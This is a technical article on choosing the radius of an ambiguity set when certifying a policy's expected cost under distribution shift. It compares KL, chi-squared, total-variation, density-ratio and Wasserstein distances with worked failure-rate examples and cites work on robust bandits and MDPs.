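# Choosing the radius of an ambiguity set when certifying a policy's cost

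## What a certified policy cost is and what the radius does

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation, such as which drug a patient receives, what interest rate a bank offers, or when a vehicle brakes. Its policy cost is the expected value of some quantity that should stay low while the policy runs, such as the share of episodes that end in failure. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The person responsible for the policy usually has a cost budget, which is the highest policy cost they will accept, and wants to know before deployment that the policy will stay within it. A certificate is a statement that the policy cost stays below some bound, together with the confidence level and the conditions under which this holds.

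The data nearly always come from somewhere other than where the policy will be used. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) describes a firm whose recommendation policy does well with American customers and which now wants to enter Europe, where it has few transactions to learn from. The mix of customers may differ there, which statisticians call covariate shift. Customers with the same age, income and education may also respond differently, which is called concept drift. Concept drift is the harder problem because its causes (culture, politics, local rules) do not appear in the data. Medicine has the same difficulty. Randomised trials admit patients by strict criteria, so a treatment that works in the trial may not work as well in a local hospital (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning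 for Contextual Bandits*).

### From a log to a bound

Suppose for the moment that the new environment matches the old one exactly. There is still a gap to cross, because a different policy collected the data. Estimating a policy's cost from such data is off-policy evaluation, and its standard tool is importance weighting. If the log holds situations $x_i$, actions $a_i$ and costs $c_i$, and the logging policy $\pi_0$ chose its actions with known probabilities, then the estimated cost of a new policy $\pi$ is

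$$\hat C(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, c_i .$$

An action that the new policy takes with probability 0.8 and the logging policy took with probability 0.2 gets a weight of 4, and an action that the new policy never takes gets a weight of 0. The method requires the logging policy to have at least occasionally tried every action the new policy takes. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) warns of high variance when the logging probabilities are small. In that case, a few episodes with very large weights can determine the estimate. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which introduces some bias but can reduce the variance a great deal, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

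To certify a policy's cost, an estimate must come with a bound. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) requires the bound to be correct with a confidence level fixed in advance and available before anyone runs the policy. Most of this literature works with rewards and so looks for lower bounds, but a cost certificate needs an upper bound. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which adds to the estimate a margin that depends on the sample variance, the range of possible values and the number of data points. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) base their bound on the estimator that divides by the sum of the weights, and report tighter intervals than the main competing methods on synthetic and real data.

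The running example is a log of 2,000 episodes, 100 of which ended in failure, so the estimated policy cost is 5%. The cost budget is 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, every importance weight is one, as if the policy being evaluated had collected the log itself. The usual normal approximation gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 5.8%. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which holds at any sample size without that approximation, gives about 6.8%. Both bounds are well below the budget, but they apply only to the environment that produced the log.

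### The ambiguity set

To cover other environments, start from the distribution $P$ of the logged environment, the nominal distribution, and admit every distribution $Q$ that lies close enough to it. These candidates together form the ambiguity set. The worst-case cost is the highest policy cost that any of them produces:

$$C(r) = \sup\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] : D(Q, P) \le r \,\}.$$

$D$ is a measure of distance between distributions, and $r$ is the radius. At $r = 0$ the set contains only $P$, and $C(0)$ is the ordinary policy cost. A larger radius can only add distributions to the set, so $C(r)$ never falls as $r$ grows. If the deployment distribution lies inside the set, its policy cost cannot exceed $C(r)$, whichever member it is. There is no such guarantee if the deployment distribution lies outside the set.

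Importance weights correct for a change of policy, while the ambiguity set accounts for a possible change in the environment.

The general approach is called distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set has no radius. It contains every distribution with the right mean and variance, including many that ample data would rule out. Researchers later moved to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, which can shrink until only the reference is left, but someone has to choose their size.

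Two measures of distance will recur. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q, P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log \frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right],$$

where $z$ stands for an outcome. In words: draw outcomes from $Q$, take the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under $Q$ than under $P$, and average. The result is a pure number, zero when the two distributions agree. It is infinite as soon as $Q$ gives any probability to an outcome that $P$ excludes, so a KL ambiguity set contains only reweightings of what the nominal distribution already holds.

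The Wasserstein distance measures movement instead. Kuhn and colleagues ask the reader to picture two distributions as piles of sand and to find the cheapest plan for reshaping one into the other. With $d(z, \hat z)$ for the distance between two outcomes and $p \ge 1$ for a chosen exponent,

$$W_p(Q, P) = \inf_{\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\!\left[d(z, \hat z)^p\right]\right)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans that carry $P$ into $Q$. With $p = 1$, a plan that moves a tenth of the sand by five metres costs half a metre. The radius thus has the units of $d$, and sand may land where there was none before, so the set can include outcomes that the log never recorded.

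A radius also depends on which distribution the set surrounds. Shen and colleagues use two radii, one for the distribution of situations and one for the distribution of costs given a situation and an action. In reinforcement learning, where each action affects the next state, *DR-SAC* (2025) puts a separate KL ball around the distribution of next states for each state-action pair. KL divergences add up along an episode, so a radius of 0.01 at each of 100 steps can amount to a total divergence of 1. In the running example, the set surrounds the distribution of episode outcomes, failure or success, and the radius applies once.

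### The worst case under KL divergence

The supremum in $C(r)$ runs over infinitely many distributions, which looks hopeless to compute. For KL it comes down to a search over one positive number. The starting point is a classical inequality, which Kuhn and colleagues credit to Donsker and Varadhan. For any bounded function $f$ of the outcome,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q, P) + \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{f}].$$

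Choose $f = \lambda \cdot \text{cost}$ for some positive $\lambda$, divide both sides by $\lambda$, and use the fact that every $Q$ in the ambiguity set has a divergence of at most $r$. The right-hand side no longer contains $Q$, so it bounds the whole set at once. This works for any $\lambda$, and the best bound comes from the $\lambda$ that makes it smallest. For bounded costs and a positive radius that best bound is exact:

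$$C(r) = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \frac{r + \log \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lambda\,\text{cost})]}{\lambda}.$$

Shen and colleagues give the same formula with $1/\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$ and cite Hu and Hong (2013). Blanchet and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for rewards and show how to compute it from data logged under another policy. They replace the expectation under $P$ with an importance-weighted average of the exponentials, dividing by the sum of the weights for stability, and then find the optimum with Newton's method.

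They also identify the worst-case distribution, which is the nominal distribution with each outcome reweighted in proportion to $\exp(\lambda^{*}\,\text{cost})$, where $\lambda^{*}$ is the optimal $\lambda$. The reweighting makes high-cost outcomes already in the log more frequent and low-cost ones rarer, but adds no new kind of outcome. Shen and colleagues consider this a weakness of KL, since a few extreme costs in the log can dominate the reweighted average.

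In the running example the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the expectation in the formula is $0.95 + 0.05\,e^{\lambda}$. With a KL radius of 0.01, the bound is 9.1% at $\lambda = 0.3$ and 9.2% at $\lambda = 1$. The minimum lies near $\lambda = 0.55$, where the worst-case failure rate is about 8.4%. At that point each logged failure counts as about 1.67 episodes and each success as about 0.96, as if the log had held 167 failures instead of 100. The policy still meets its 10% budget, but even this small radius puts the worst-case failure rate about two thirds above the logged rate of 5%.

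### Finite data and a changed environment

We have not yet explained the choice of 0.01. There are two different reasons to use a radius above zero, and the formula for $C(r)$ is the same for both.

The first is that the log is finite. The true failure rate in the logged environment might be 5.5% when 2,000 episodes happened to show 5%. A radius that allows for this and nothing else is a sampling radius, and it can shrink as the log grows. Kuhn and colleagues describe the limit: if the reference distribution converges to the true one while the size parameter decays to zero, the robust problem turns into the ordinary problem under the true distribution. (With continuous costs even this takes care. A KL ball around the raw log contains a true distribution that has a density with probability zero, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes,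 because such a distribution gives no probability to any single logged value. Failure or success is a two-valued outcome and escapes the problem.)

The other reason is that deployment may differ from the logged environment. A radius that allows for this difference is a shift radius, and more logging does not reduce it. For example, the policy might be deployed in a city that behaves exactly like the logged environment, or in one where failures are twice as common. The log is the same in either case, so a million more episodes from the old environment would pin down its failure rate almost perfectly but would not show which city comes next.

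The running example shows how the two allowances combine. Take the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in the logged environment, by the normal approximation, as the nominal rate, and then apply a shift radius of 0.01 in KL divergence:

| Logged episodes, 5% of them failures | Upper bound for the logged environment | Worst case with a shift radius of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| 20,000 | 5.3% | 8.7% |
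| Unlimited | 5.0% | 8.4% |

Ten times as much data would lower the certified cost by 0.7 percentage points. Unlimited data would lower it by one point, leaving it 3.4 points above the logged rate because of the shift radius.

A simulation in *Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2025) separates the two effects in much the same way. It bounds the average change in welfare among the worst-affected quarter of a population, so lower is worse and a bound fails when it is above the true value. Lambros and Melo spread a training population over several simulated markets, then created a target population by moving half the weight of the two best-off markets onto the two worst-off. Even with the training population known exactly, the bound at a radius of zero was −0.091, while the true value in the target population was −0.206. They measured the radius by a chi-squared divergence, which averages the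 squared departure of $Q(z)/P(z)$ from one, and the bound became valid at a radius of 0.028.

Lambros and Melo then added sampling error, simulating 300 samples at each of three sizes. At radius zero, the bound almost never held at any sample size. For the bound to hold 95% of the time, the radius had to be about 0.20 with 40 observations, 0.09 with 150 and 0.06 with 600. As the sample grows, the required radius approaches 0.028, the part due to the change in population. They therefore recommend a radius on the order of the expected shift plus a margin that depends on sample size.

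That is sensible advice, but they could find the radius of 0.028 only because they had constructed the target population. That radius is also specific to the direction of their shift. The target population was at a divergence of 0.080 from the training population, so their theorem requires a radius of 0.080 for a guarantee. The smaller radius was enough because the shift was not the most harmful one possible at that divergence. An analyst who does not know the direction of the shift cannot count on a radius smaller than the divergence being enough.

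Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for any radius the analyst fixes beforehand, their estimate of the worst-case value approaches the true worst-case value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of logged data points. A long log therefore allows a precise estimate of the worst case within that radius, but it doesn't determine what the radius should be. They also remark that much of the earlier work used distributional robustness to prevent overfitting, without considering a change of environment, so a rule for the radius borrowed from that work may well be a rule for a sampling radius.

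Neither kind of radius is designed to correct a nominal distribution that is wrong for other reasons. If an unrecorded factor influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes (a doctor's impression of how ill a patient looked, say), the importance-weighted estimate is biased no matter how long the log is. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) says that a robust method offers some resilience to this bias, but that the ambiguity set is centred on the wrong distribution, so the worst case is taken over the wrong neighbourhood. It proposes widening the set to also cover a bounded amount of hidden influence, but leaves the details to future work. Its experiments are partly synthetic, and it calls testing on real policy data from several sites an important next step.

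## What one unit of radius measures

In the running example, a radius of 0.01 raised the worst-case failure rate from 5% to 8.4%. The calculation used KL divergence, put the ambiguity set around the distribution of episode outcomes, and applied the radius once per episode. Under other choices, the same radius gives a worst-case failure rate as low as 5.01% or as high as 63%, so a reader can learn almost nothing about the certificate from the radius alone.

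### Five distances

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. Because the divergence is an average, an outcome that stays rare adds little to it, even if it becomes many times more common. At a radius of 0.01, the 5% failure rate can grow by a factor of 1.67, but an outcome that makes up one in 10,000 logged episodes can become nearly 38 times as common. Bounding KL(P, Q) instead of KL(Q, P) gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood ambiguity set, and raises the worst case in the running example from 8.4% to 8.7%.

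A bound on the density ratio limits each outcome separately, so none can be more than $\Gamma$ times as common as in the log. The worst-case cost is then the average over the highest-cost $1/\Gamma$ share of episodes. With $\Gamma = 2$, that share is half the log and includes all 100 failures, so the worst-case failure rate is 10%.

The chi-squared divergence has a reading in terms of the cost itself. From a formula that Kuhn and colleagues prove, it follows that

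$$C(r) \le \mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost}] + \sqrt{r \cdot \mathrm{Var}_P(\text{cost})}.$$

The square root of the radius is the number of standard deviations by which the average cost can rise. A radius of 0.01 allows a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is 2.2 percentage points in the running example.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so a radius of 0.01 allows the failure rate to rise by up to one percentage point. Kuhn and colleagues scale it to run from 0 to 1, but *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) uses a definition that gives twice the value. Under that definition, a radius of 0.01 allows a rise of only half a percentage point.

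The Wasserstein distance has the same units as the metric on outcomes, and in the table below, failure and success are one unit apart. The table uses $\log \Gamma$ as the radius for the density ratio so that a radius of zero means no shift, as it does for the Wasserstein distance.

| Distance | Worst-case failure rate at a radius of 0.01 | Size of a shift from 5% to 10% failures |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 8.4% | 0.021 |
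| KL divergence, arguments swapped | 8.7% | 0.017 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.2% | 0.053 |
| Total variation (scaled 0 to 1) | 6.0% | 0.05 |
| Density ratio, $\log \Gamma$ | 5.05% | 0.69 |
| Wasserstein, p = 1 | 6.0% | 0.05 |
| Wasserstein, p = 2 | 5.01% | 0.22 |

The values in the right-hand column all measure the same change, a doubling of the failure rate, but they differ by a factor of about 40. An analyst who takes a radius from a paper that used one distance and uses it with another could easily be wrong by that much.

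The same thing happens with real data. Shen and colleagues evaluated a treatment policy on a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, after removing from the training data half of the patients who were not fully conscious. The cost counted adverse events within 14 days, with extra weight for death. The average cost was 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. With a KL radius of 0.1, the worst-case cost was 0.374, which is below the test average. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, it was at least 0.79, about twice the test average.

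### Outcomes that never appear in the log

Like KL sets, chi-squared sets and sets with a density-ratio bound contain only reweightings of the nominal distribution. A total variation set of radius 0.01, by contrast, allows one episode in a hundred to become anything, including an outcome with zero probability under the nominal distribution. Kuhn and colleagues connect this to Huber's older model from robust statistics, in which an arbitrary source contaminates a fraction of the sample. They also note that most papers use a restricted version of the total variation set that excludes new outcomes, so the name of the distance alone doesn't tell readers whether a set includes them.

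Suppose an ordinary failure costs 1, an injury would cost 50, and the log has an average cost of 0.05 and no injuries. No KL radius, however large, gives a worst-case cost above 1. A total variation radius of 0.01 allows 1% of episodes to change from successes to injuries, which raises the worst-case cost to 0.55. Neither bound seems satisfactory, because the KL bound leaves out the event people probably worry about most, and the total variation bound lets probability move to an injury as easily as to an ordinary failure.

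With a Wasserstein distance, the analyst decides how far an injury lies from other outcomes. If injuries lie ten units from every other outcome, a radius of 0.01 allows 0.1% of episodes to end in one, and the worst-case cost is 0.10. If they lie two units away, the worst-case cost is 0.30. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) says the crucial advantage of Wasserstein sets over divergence sets is that they can include new outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) objects that KL sets leave out too many relevant distributions. It also compares Wasserstein sets with sets based on Burg entropy (KL with its arguments swapped), choosing each radius so that the set contains the true distribution at least 95% of the time. The worst-case distribution from the Burg set had gaps and lacked symmetry, while the one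 from the Wasserstein set looked more realistic.

As with KL, a small ball around the raw log in any of these divergences misses every continuous distribution, such as the distribution of a stopping distance. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the ball contains every distribution once the radius reaches a threshold that depends on the divergence. For total variation on the 0-to-1 scale, that threshold is 1, the largest value the distance can take. The analyst has to group the outcomes into bins or smooth the log first, and the value of the radius then depends on the choice of bins or smoothing.

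### Somebody has to choose the metric

Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, give an example of what a metric adds. In the country where a cash-transfer experiment takes place, 10% of pupils live one mile from school, 80% live two miles away and 10% live ten miles away. In one target country the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, and in another they are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both targets have a KL divergence of 1.456 from the experiment, because KL depends on the shares but not on the distances. The Wasserstein distances are 0.70 and 5.60 miles. If the pupils in the experiment who live ten miles away had lived one mile away instead, the KL divergence to either target would be infinite, because the experiment would include nobody at ten miles. The Wasserstein distances would be 1.40 and 6.50 miles.

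This is an improvement only if miles are the right scale for the problem. The same shifts measure 1.13 and 9.01 in kilometres. If attendance falls sharply between one mile and two and hardly changes after that, the first target differs from the experiment in a way that affects attendance, and the second may not.

The choice is harder when a metric combines several quantities. Adjaho and Christensen add changes in outcomes to changes in personal characteristics. If outcomes and characteristics have comparable units, they use ordinary Euclidean distance for the characteristics. Otherwise, they rescale the characteristics. With a single characteristic, a change of one standard deviation then counts as much as a change of one standard deviation in the untreated outcome. This is a sensible default, but it treats one-standard-deviation changes in age and blood pressure as equally large, whatever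 their effect on cost.

When outcomes are unbounded, the radius equals the largest possible change in the average treatment effect, in the units of the outcome. In an application to a business training programme for women who run firms in rural Kenya, average profits of untreated firms drifted by about 13 shillings a year. For a policymaker who acts four years after the experiment, the suggested radius is about 50 shillings, a little under a third of the estimated effect of 157 shillings. It seems hard to choose a radius in nats, such as 0.02, by similar reasoning.

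Shen and colleagues use a squared distance without taking the square root afterwards, so their radius is in squared units. If every patient in the target hospital were three years older, the shift would measure 9, not 3.

### Contexts, outcomes and the cost itself

Under KL, the contributions of covariate shift and concept drift add up. The probability of a context $x$ (a situation in which the policy has to act) together with an outcome $y$ is a product, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging under $Q$ gives the chain rule:

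$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y}, P_{X,Y}) = \mathrm{KL}(Q_X, P_X) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_X}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y \mid x}, P_{Y \mid x})\big].$$

The policy's choice of actions adds nothing, because the same policy runs in both environments. The second term averages over the new contexts, not the logged ones.

Suppose 80% of the logged episodes took place by day, with a failure rate of 2.5%, and 20% at night, with a failure rate of 15%, so the overall failure rate is 5%. In the new city, 40% of episodes take place at night. This shift in contexts has a KL divergence of 0.105 and raises the overall failure rate to 7.5%. If the failure rate at night also rises from 15% to 20%, the outcome term adds only 0.0036 to the divergence, but the overall failure rate rises to 9.5%. The shift in contexts therefore makes up about 97% of the total divergence and adds 2.5 percentage points to the failure rate, while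 the change in outcomes makes up the other 3% and adds 2 points. The KL divergence of a shift is a poor guide to how much it raises the failure rate.

Blanchet and colleagues cover both kinds of shift with a single KL radius. This is simple, but it allows the entire radius to go to whichever shift does the most damage. With a radius of 0.108, the total for the new city, the worst-case failure rate is about 18%, nearly twice the true 9.5%.

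In the two-radius set of Shen and colleagues, $\varepsilon_x$ limits the shift in contexts and $\varepsilon_c$ the shift in costs. With $P_{x,a}$ for the distribution of costs after action $a$ in context $x$, their worst-case cost is

$$\sup_{D(Q_X, P_X) \le \varepsilon_x} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_X}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ \sup_{D(Q_{x,a}, P_{x,a}) \le \varepsilon_c} \mathbb{E}_{Q_{x,a}}[\text{cost}] \Big].$$

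The calculation first finds the worst expected cost for each context and action, then uses those costs to find the worst mix of contexts. Their $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, but the same two steps work with KL. In the day-and-night example, KL radii of 0.01 for contexts and 0.01 for costs give a worst-case failure rate of about 9%. By the chain rule, every distribution in this set lies within 0.02 of the nominal one, so a single radius of 0.02 also covers the set, but it gives a worst-case rate of 9.9%. The separate radii give a tighter bound because they don't allow the whole 0.02 to go into one kind of shift.

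An analyst who expects only covariate shift can set $\varepsilon_c$ to zero. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* makes the opposite assumption. It puts a ball around the distribution of outcomes at each covariate value, so the average outcome at any value changes by at most the radius.

The effect of a radius on a particular policy also depends on what can shift. Adjaho and Christensen show that if only outcomes can shift, and they are unbounded, a radius of $\varepsilon$ lowers the worst-case welfare of every policy by exactly $\varepsilon$. If people's characteristics can shift as well, some people cross the line between treatment and no treatment. In two artificial populations with the same average treatment effect, the worst-case welfare of the same policy initially fell by 2.5 times the radius in one and by 5 times the radius in the other, where people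 with large treatment effects were close to the line. So the radius can be interpreted as a change in the average treatment effect but not, in this case, as a change in the policy's welfare.

### A radius on all features can be far too large

A certificate bounds cost, so the only shift that ultimately matters is the shift in the distribution of costs. The data-processing inequality relates this to the shift in the full data $Z$:

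$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\text{cost}}, P_{\text{cost}}) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q_Z, P_Z).$$

Donsker and Varadhan's inequality, which the previous section used to compute the worst case, also gives the KL divergence between two data distributions as a maximum over all bounded functions of the data. Restricting the maximum to functions that depend on the data only through the cost gives the KL divergence between the two cost distributions, which therefore cannot be larger. The same argument works for chi-squared and total variation. For Wasserstein distances, if moving an outcome by one unit changes its cost by at most $L$, the distance between the cost distributions is at most $L$ times the distance between the data distributions.

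The context distribution can shift much more than the cost distribution. In the new city, where 40% of episodes are at night and the day and night failure rates are unchanged, the contexts shift by 0.105 nats and the costs by 0.0057. Using the context shift as the radius gives a worst-case failure rate of 17.6%, so the policy is rejected, even though its true rate of 7.5% is within the 10% budget. Adding features can widen the gap, because it never reduces the divergence between contexts. Twenty features that are irrelevant to the cost and independent of each other, each with a shift of 0.05 nats, add 1 nat. If the log records the city's name, the divergence is infinite for any new city, even one where the policy fails as often as before.

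The shift in cost usually can't be measured directly because nobody has run the policy in the new environment, but contexts there are often easy to observe. A radius measured on contexts is valid, though loose, as long as the distribution of outcomes in each context stays the same. If that distribution changes, the radius may well be too small. For example, a city with the same share of night driving but twice the failure rate in every context has a context shift of zero.

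A coarser description of the contexts can help. Recording only whether it is day or night gives a far smaller divergence than using a full sensor record, and the radius remains valid if the daytime and nighttime failure rates carry over to the new city. A coarse description is also closer to what a domain expert could judge, which will matter for elicitation. Anyone who borrows a radius from other sites, as in the Michigan voting study discussed later, also needs to know which variables were used to compute it.

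### Per step or per episode

The chain rule also explains why KL divergences add up along an episode. Let $P(\cdot \mid s, a)$ be the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. If both environments start from the same distribution of states, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{\text{episode}}, P_{\text{episode}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),\, P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t))\big].$$

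A radius of 0.001 per step allows a divergence of up to 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 over a 200-step episode. In the running example, the worst-case failure rate is 6.0% with a radius of 0.001 for the whole episode and 23.6% with a radius of 0.2.

The second figure is an upper bound, and how close the per-step set comes to it depends on the task. If each of the 200 steps has the same small chance of ending the episode in failure, a 5% failure rate per episode corresponds to a chance of about 0.026% per step. A KL radius of 0.001 per step allows that chance to rise to 0.126%, which raises the episode failure rate to about 22%, close to the upper bound. With a radius of 0.01 per step, the episode failure rate can reach 63%.

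Per-step sets are the usual choice in multistage problems. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the general problem with a new ambiguity set at every stage, conditional on what has happened so far. Other distances accumulate differently from KL. Density-ratio bounds multiply, so a factor of 1.01 per step becomes 7.3 over 200 steps. Wasserstein distances follow no general rule, because the total depends on whether the system dampens or amplifies small disturbances.

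Converting a per-episode divergence to a per-step radius is riskier than the reverse, because the shift may not be spread evenly across steps. A divergence of 0.2 over a 200-step episode averages 0.001 per step. But if the whole shift comes from one difficult junction that each episode crosses once, the divergence there is 0.2, and a set with a radius of 0.001 in every state does not contain the new environment.

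### Rectangularity

Methods for long episodes usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They compute the worst case as if an adversary picked the transition probabilities from the ambiguity set. Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, build this set from a separate set for each state, with the uncertain quantities independent across states. This property is called s-rectangularity. If the adversary also chooses separately for each action, as with the KL balls in DR-SAC, the set is sa-rectangular.

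The reason for the assumption is computational. Without it the general problem is strongly NP-hard, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every large instance quickly. With it, the worst case follows from a recursion. If $V(s)$ is the worst-case cost from state $s$ to the end of the episode, then in the sa-rectangular case

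$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sup_{D(Q,\, P(\cdot \mid s,a)) \le r} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim Q}\big[\text{cost}(s,a,s') + V(s')\big].$$

The adversary solves one small problem at a time, and its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other.

That independence also makes the bound more conservative. Suppose every episode passes through two junctions, each with a 2.5% failure rate, and traffic that builds up at one relieves the other. In any real city, one junction can reach 4% only when the other drops to 1%, so the failure rate per episode stays near 5%. A rectangular set large enough to allow 4% at either junction allows it at both together, so the certificate has to cover a worst case of 7.8%, even though no city behaves this way.

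The same can happen between two actions in one state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which the first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1 - p$. A policy that picks between them by a coin toss reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. If $p$ can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and the adversary chooses it separately for each action, the chance falls to 40%. An s-rectangular set can require both actions to share the same $p$, because they belong to the same state, but an sa-rectangular set cannot.

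An ambiguity set can also link the transition probabilities of some states and leave the others independent. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes such sets for decision-makers who believe that only part of the system has common causes. A fully rectangular bound is still valid whenever the shift in every state stays within the radius. A radius shrunk until the bound looks reasonable no longer describes how far any single state's transition probabilities might shift.

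| Distance | Units | Shifts the set contains | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Nats | Reweightings of logged outcomes, including large relative increases in rare ones | Measuring it on every feature in the log, or reading a per-step value as a per-episode one |
| Chi-squared divergence | None; its square root counts standard deviations of cost | Reweightings of logged outcomes | Reusing a value that someone chose for KL |
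| Total variation | Share of probability, from 0 to 1 | Any change to a share r of episodes, including new outcomes unless the set is restricted | Mixing up two definitions that differ by a factor of two |
| Density-ratio bound | Factor $\Gamma$, starting at 1 | Reweightings in which no outcome becomes more than $\Gamma$ times as common | Forgetting that the factors multiply over the steps of an episode |
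| Wasserstein distance | Those of the chosen metric, squared if the transport cost is squared without a root | Movement of outcomes, including to values that the log lacks | Accepting a default metric, so that a change of units changes the certificate |

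## Setting the radius from sample size

Nearly all the rules below for setting a sampling radius assume that the logged episodes are independent draws from one distribution $P$. The analyst sees only the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which gives each of the $n$ episodes a weight of $1/n$, and wants a bound that holds for 95% of the logs that $P$ might have produced. The analyst can make the ambiguity set large enough to contain $P$, or require only that the worst-case cost exceed the true cost, which takes a much smaller radius.

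### Covering the whole distribution

If the set contains $P$, the worst-case cost is at least the true cost, whatever the policy and whatever the cost function. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn follow this route in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. For the Wasserstein distance with $p = 1$ and a large enough log, their radius is

$$r_n = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/\max(d,\,2)},$$

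where $d$ is the number of dimensions of an outcome and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of missing $P$, here 5%. (Two dimensions need a slightly more complicated formula.) The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how quickly the tails of $P$ fall off. Bounded outcomes always meet the theorem's condition on the tails. For unbounded ones the analyst has to assume something about events too rare to show up in the log.

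The radius depends much more on the dimension $d$ than on the confidence level, which enters only through a logarithm. When $d > 2$, halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions.

A simple example shows that this is not an artefact of the proof. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two outcomes is their largest difference in any coordinate. Turning $P$ into $\hat P_n$ means moving all the probability to logged points, so the Wasserstein distance is at least the average distance from a random point of the cube to its nearest logged point. The region within $s$ of one logged point has a volume of at most $(2s)^{10}$, so with 2,000 logged points, at least a share $1 - 2000\,(2s)^{10}$ of the cube is farther than $s$ from all of them. Integrating this share over the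 values of $s$ for which it is positive gives an average distance of at least 0.21, wherever the logged points fall. With two million points, the average is still at least 0.106.

The radius is far easier to set when the cost is one-dimensional. On a bounded interval, the Wasserstein distance is at most the width of the interval times the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality keeps that gap below $\sqrt{\log(2/\beta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1-\beta$. For a ball around the raw log, these two steps give a radius without unknown constants. In the running example, the radius is 0.030 and the upper bound on the failure rate is 8.0%. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) uses the same two steps but centres the set on a corrected forecasting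 model, so its radius has a second term for the error of the correction, which the analyst has to bound separately.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their own formula in practice. Its constants are loose, so the ball misses $P$ much less often than the stated 5%. The formula also ignores everything about the data except the sample size. The bound may also hold even when the ball misses $P$. In their simulated portfolio of ten assets, the radii that worked best shrank roughly like $n^{-1/2}$, while the formula's radius shrinks like $n^{-1/10}$.

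The last of their reasons explains most of this gap. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the Wasserstein distance with $p = 1$ is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any function with slope at most 1. A radius that covers $P$ therefore bounds the error in the averages of all such functions at once, but a certificate needs a bound for only one of them. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2023) proves guarantees for radii of order $n^{-1/2}$, without the penalty for dimension, under conditions on the loss.

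### Covering only the cost

For each possible cost $c$, let $R(c)$ be the smallest divergence from $\hat P_n$ at which some reweighting of the logged episodes has an average cost of $c$. The true cost lies between the lowest and highest costs over a ball of radius $r$ exactly when $R(\text{true cost}) \le r$. It is therefore enough to know how large $R(\text{true cost})$ tends to be. The theory of empirical likelihood, an older branch of statistics, shows that for KL divergence $2n\,R(\text{true cost})$ approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom as the log grows. The 95% quantile of that distribution is 3.84, so the radius is

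$$r = \frac{3.84}{2n}.$$

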